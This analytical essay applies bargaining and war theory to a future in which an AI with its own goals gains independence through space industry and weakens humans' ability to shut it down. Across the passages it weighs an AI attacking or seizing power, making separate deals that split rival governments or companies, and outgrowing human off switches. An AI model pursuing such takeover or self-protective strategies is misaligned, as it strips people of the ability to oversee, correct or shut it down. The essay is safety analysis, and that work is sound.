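Trade wouldn't guarantee peace, because each side would still want to attack if it expected the other to. Suppose continued trade is worth *V* to each side and humans think the AI will cooperate with probability *q*. For humans, trading is then worth *qV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Trading is the better choice if *q* is above 50 percent when *V* is 6,000, or above about 17 percent when *V* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein thought giving the AI legal rights would help by showing it that people intended to cooperate.

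Fearon described a case that seems to contradict Salib and Goldstein. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who trusts the other may be dead before he can retaliate. But the gunslingers have nothing to sell each other. If each needed the other alive to make a living, shooting him would no longer be the best outcome. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on whether the AI would gain more from trading with humans and employing them than from attacking them.

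Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. According to a review that Salib and Goldstein cited, about twice as many studies link trade to peace as link it to conflict. In one experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither Israelis nor Palestinians were about to become independent of everyone else on Earth, so the result may not apply to AIs that could.

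Trade would also make people less eager to attack before their power faded. If peaceful trade were worth 0.3 to humans in every period, the threshold in the earlier formula would fall from 0.77 to about 0.43. But this holds only if humans keep those gains. An AI that could set all the terms once human power had faded might take the gains for itself, and people who expected this would be as tempted to attack early as they would be without trade.

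### When the AI needs nothing from Earth

Salib and Goldstein accepted that their solution fails if humans have nothing to offer. Peace in their model also requires that nobody knows when trade will end. A self-sufficient industry in space could give trade a known end date. If everyone knew that the AI would finish its chip factory in 2045 and then stop buying from Earth, neither side would have trade to protect after that. Each would expect the other to attack then and would want to attack slightly earlier. The other side could predict this and plan to attack earlier still, so cooperation might break down years before the factory opened.

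Salib and Goldstein are optimistic mainly because comparative advantage might lead an AI to pay people for work it could do better itself. In their example, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible hires people to maintain its servers so it doesn't have to use any of its chips to control repair robots. An AI on the Moon could similarly hire people on Earth to steer its robots by radio, without launching anyone.

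How much people could earn by working for an AI depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein thought that an AI short of energy would have no use for human workers, because people need energy too. An AI short of chips might hire them, since people don't need AI chips to live. Space could help human workers, because an industry there with plenty of sunlight but only simple chips would probably run short of computing before power.

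Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If running the chips to do an hour of a person's work cost an AI $2, it would never pay that person more than $2 an hour. As chips became cheaper, that limit would fall, possibly below what people need to live on. Trade might continue, but the AI would gain so little from it that losing it would hardly matter.

An AI that needed nothing from Earth might also have less to gain by attacking. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the attacker's payoff is 5,000 because it takes everything the other side has. But Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that an AI with solar collectors throughout the solar system might gain little by taking it. Its main reason to attack would be fear that people would try to shut it down or build a rival AI. People might therefore be safer if they could no longer threaten it, though they would be relying entirely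 on its indifference.

Salib and Goldstein wanted to delay this situation by attaching duties to AI systems' rights. They suggested forbidding AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or investing in weapons, and fining any that broke these rules. Governments could add a ban on making chips off Earth. An AI with property and contracts on Earth would have something to lose by breaking the ban, but courts would need to enforce it before the AI had moved most of its wealth out of their reach.

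### What else could hold a bargain together

Other AI systems might help enforce an agreement. An AI that broke its promises to people and seized most of the solar system would also threaten AI systems with different goals, and those might join people in resisting it. But Salib and Goldstein noted that copies with identical goals would behave as a single player if they could coordinate, so many copies would not necessarily mean many independent parties. AI systems with different goals could also agree to divide humanity's share among themselves, and people would then face all of them at once.

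The values that developers gave the AI could matter more. Conflicting goals can still partly overlap. In one example, Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals. An AI that had most of the Sun's energy would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, so even a slight concern for people might be enough for it to do so. This protection wouldn't weaken as the AI grew stronger, because it doesn't depend on what people can sell or destroy. However, nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend, and developers might discover a mistake only after losing the power to correct it.

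Slow growth in space would make a preventive war less likely. Suppose the human chance of winning fell by three percentage points a year, from 80 to 20 percent over 20 years, and people valued each year 90 percent as much as the one before. The drop in any single year would be too small to make fighting the better choice, provided that the AI made large concessions to people at the start. If fighting would lose people the equivalent of a tenth of the total being divided, the AI would have to let them have 97 percent of that total in the first year.

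People would still end up weak, but they would have two decades to build other protections. However, self-copying industries speed up as they grow, so limits on growth would matter most late, when they would be hardest to enforce.

Peace could hold if each side could badly hurt the other. Salib and Goldstein argued that even an unreliable off switch would make an attack on humans riskier. They also suggested a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. People can live without those chips more easily than an AI can. In the third row of the first table, raising the AI's cost of conflict from 0.05 to 0.3 would increase the human share under Nash's split from 7.5 to 20 percent, even though people's chance of winning would still be only 10 percent.

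If the AI had chip factories in space, it could replace its chips without Earth, and humans could no longer threaten to shut it down by withholding them. Governments would then have to deter it with weapons that could reach its machines, which might be scattered across the solar system, while nearly everyone they were protecting lived on one planet. They would also have to maintain those weapons indefinitely. Powell showed that at least one side will prefer war if fighting would use up fewer resources than deterrence does. For example, if each side spent 6 percent of their combined resources on weapons every year, deterrence would take 12 percent a year. If a war would permanently reduce those resources by only 10 percent, at least one side would do better by fighting.

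None of these supports looks strong enough by itself. Trade and mutual vulnerability work best while the AI still has important interests on Earth. Good values would last longer, but people can't yet verify them. An agreement would be safest if people and AI made it early and it limited how quickly the AI could become independent.

### Losing the switch without leaving Earth

People could lose much of their bargaining power even if every computer stayed on Earth. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on AI, turning it off would hurt people far more than the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. In the last row of the first table, people still have an 80 percent chance of winning a conflict, but the harm it would do them rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Their share falls from 80 to 60 percent under Nash's split, and from 70 to 30 percent in the worst deal they would accept.

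Growing dependence can also create pressure to act early. If people have an 80 percent chance of winning whether they fight now or later, and fighting now costs 0.1, then fighting now is worth 0.7. If they expect the cost to rise to 0.5 and the AI to set the terms after that, waiting is worth 0.37. By this formula, acting immediately is better if the cost would later rise above about 0.13.

People would probably not act to limit their dependence on AI, because it increases through many small decisions that each look sensible. A hospital that uses AI to read scans saves money and perhaps lives, and it has no reason to consider how this affects humanity's bargaining position. Its managers also can't stop other hospitals from doing the same. Governments could reduce the danger by requiring essential services to practice running without AI, which would make a shutdown less disruptive and the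 threat of one easier to believe.

This complicates Salib and Goldstein's solution. Trade helps keep the peace by making each side depend on the other, but that dependence can become one-sided. Suppose that in a conflict each side would lose the equivalent of half the value they are bargaining over, and humans would have an 80 percent chance of winning. The Nash bargaining solution would give humans 80 percent of the value. If the AI then built its own supply chain and its expected loss fell to 5 percent, the human share would drop to 57.5 percent, even though the off switch would work as well as before. People who trade with an AI therefore need to watch whether it is becoming less dependent on them while they become more dependent on it.

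### More than one human side

The models so far treat humanity as a single player, but an AI could bargain with rival countries separately. Suppose two groups of countries could together get 80 percent of whatever was at stake and would split it equally, taking 40 percent each, but neither group could beat the AI by itself. The AI might offer one group 45 percent to stay out of any conflict, which is more than that group would get from the alliance. The other group might then have to settle for 20 percent, leaving the AI with 35 percent instead of the 20 percent it would get if the groups stayed united.

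The groups might do even worse if each feared being left out. Either might then agree to cooperate for slightly more than 20 percent, and together they would end up with about half of what they could have had. The favored group would also have a commitment problem, because once the AI no longer needed its help, the group would have no more power to enforce its deal than anyone else.

Leaders may also want something different from what is best for their country. Powell showed that a ruling party might prefer war to a good settlement if victory would help it stay in power. Suppose a party values only what it controls. If it makes a deal with the AI, it has a 50 percent chance of staying in power, so even a deal that gave its country everything would be worth only 0.5 to the party. If it fights, it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and a win would give the country nine-tenths of what was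 at stake and the party a 90 percent chance of staying in power. Fighting is worth about 0.65 to the party (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). By the same reasoning, a different party could accept a terrible deal because the AI had promised to keep it in office.

A company that controlled an orbital fleet could also make its own deal with the AI, perhaps before its government knew there was anything to negotiate. To prevent this, governments would need to agree in advance to share any offers they received and to reject separate deals. They would find it hard to trust one another to keep the agreement.

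The shift in power might start a war between countries before any AI escaped human control. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one country develops superintelligence. It concludes that the risk of a preemptive war is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. Off-world computing could add to that risk. If the United States were about to move its most advanced AI beyond the reach of Chinese weapons, China might expect to lose its ability to sabotage the project, which would give it a reason to strike while the chips were still on Earth, whether or not the AI had goals of its own.
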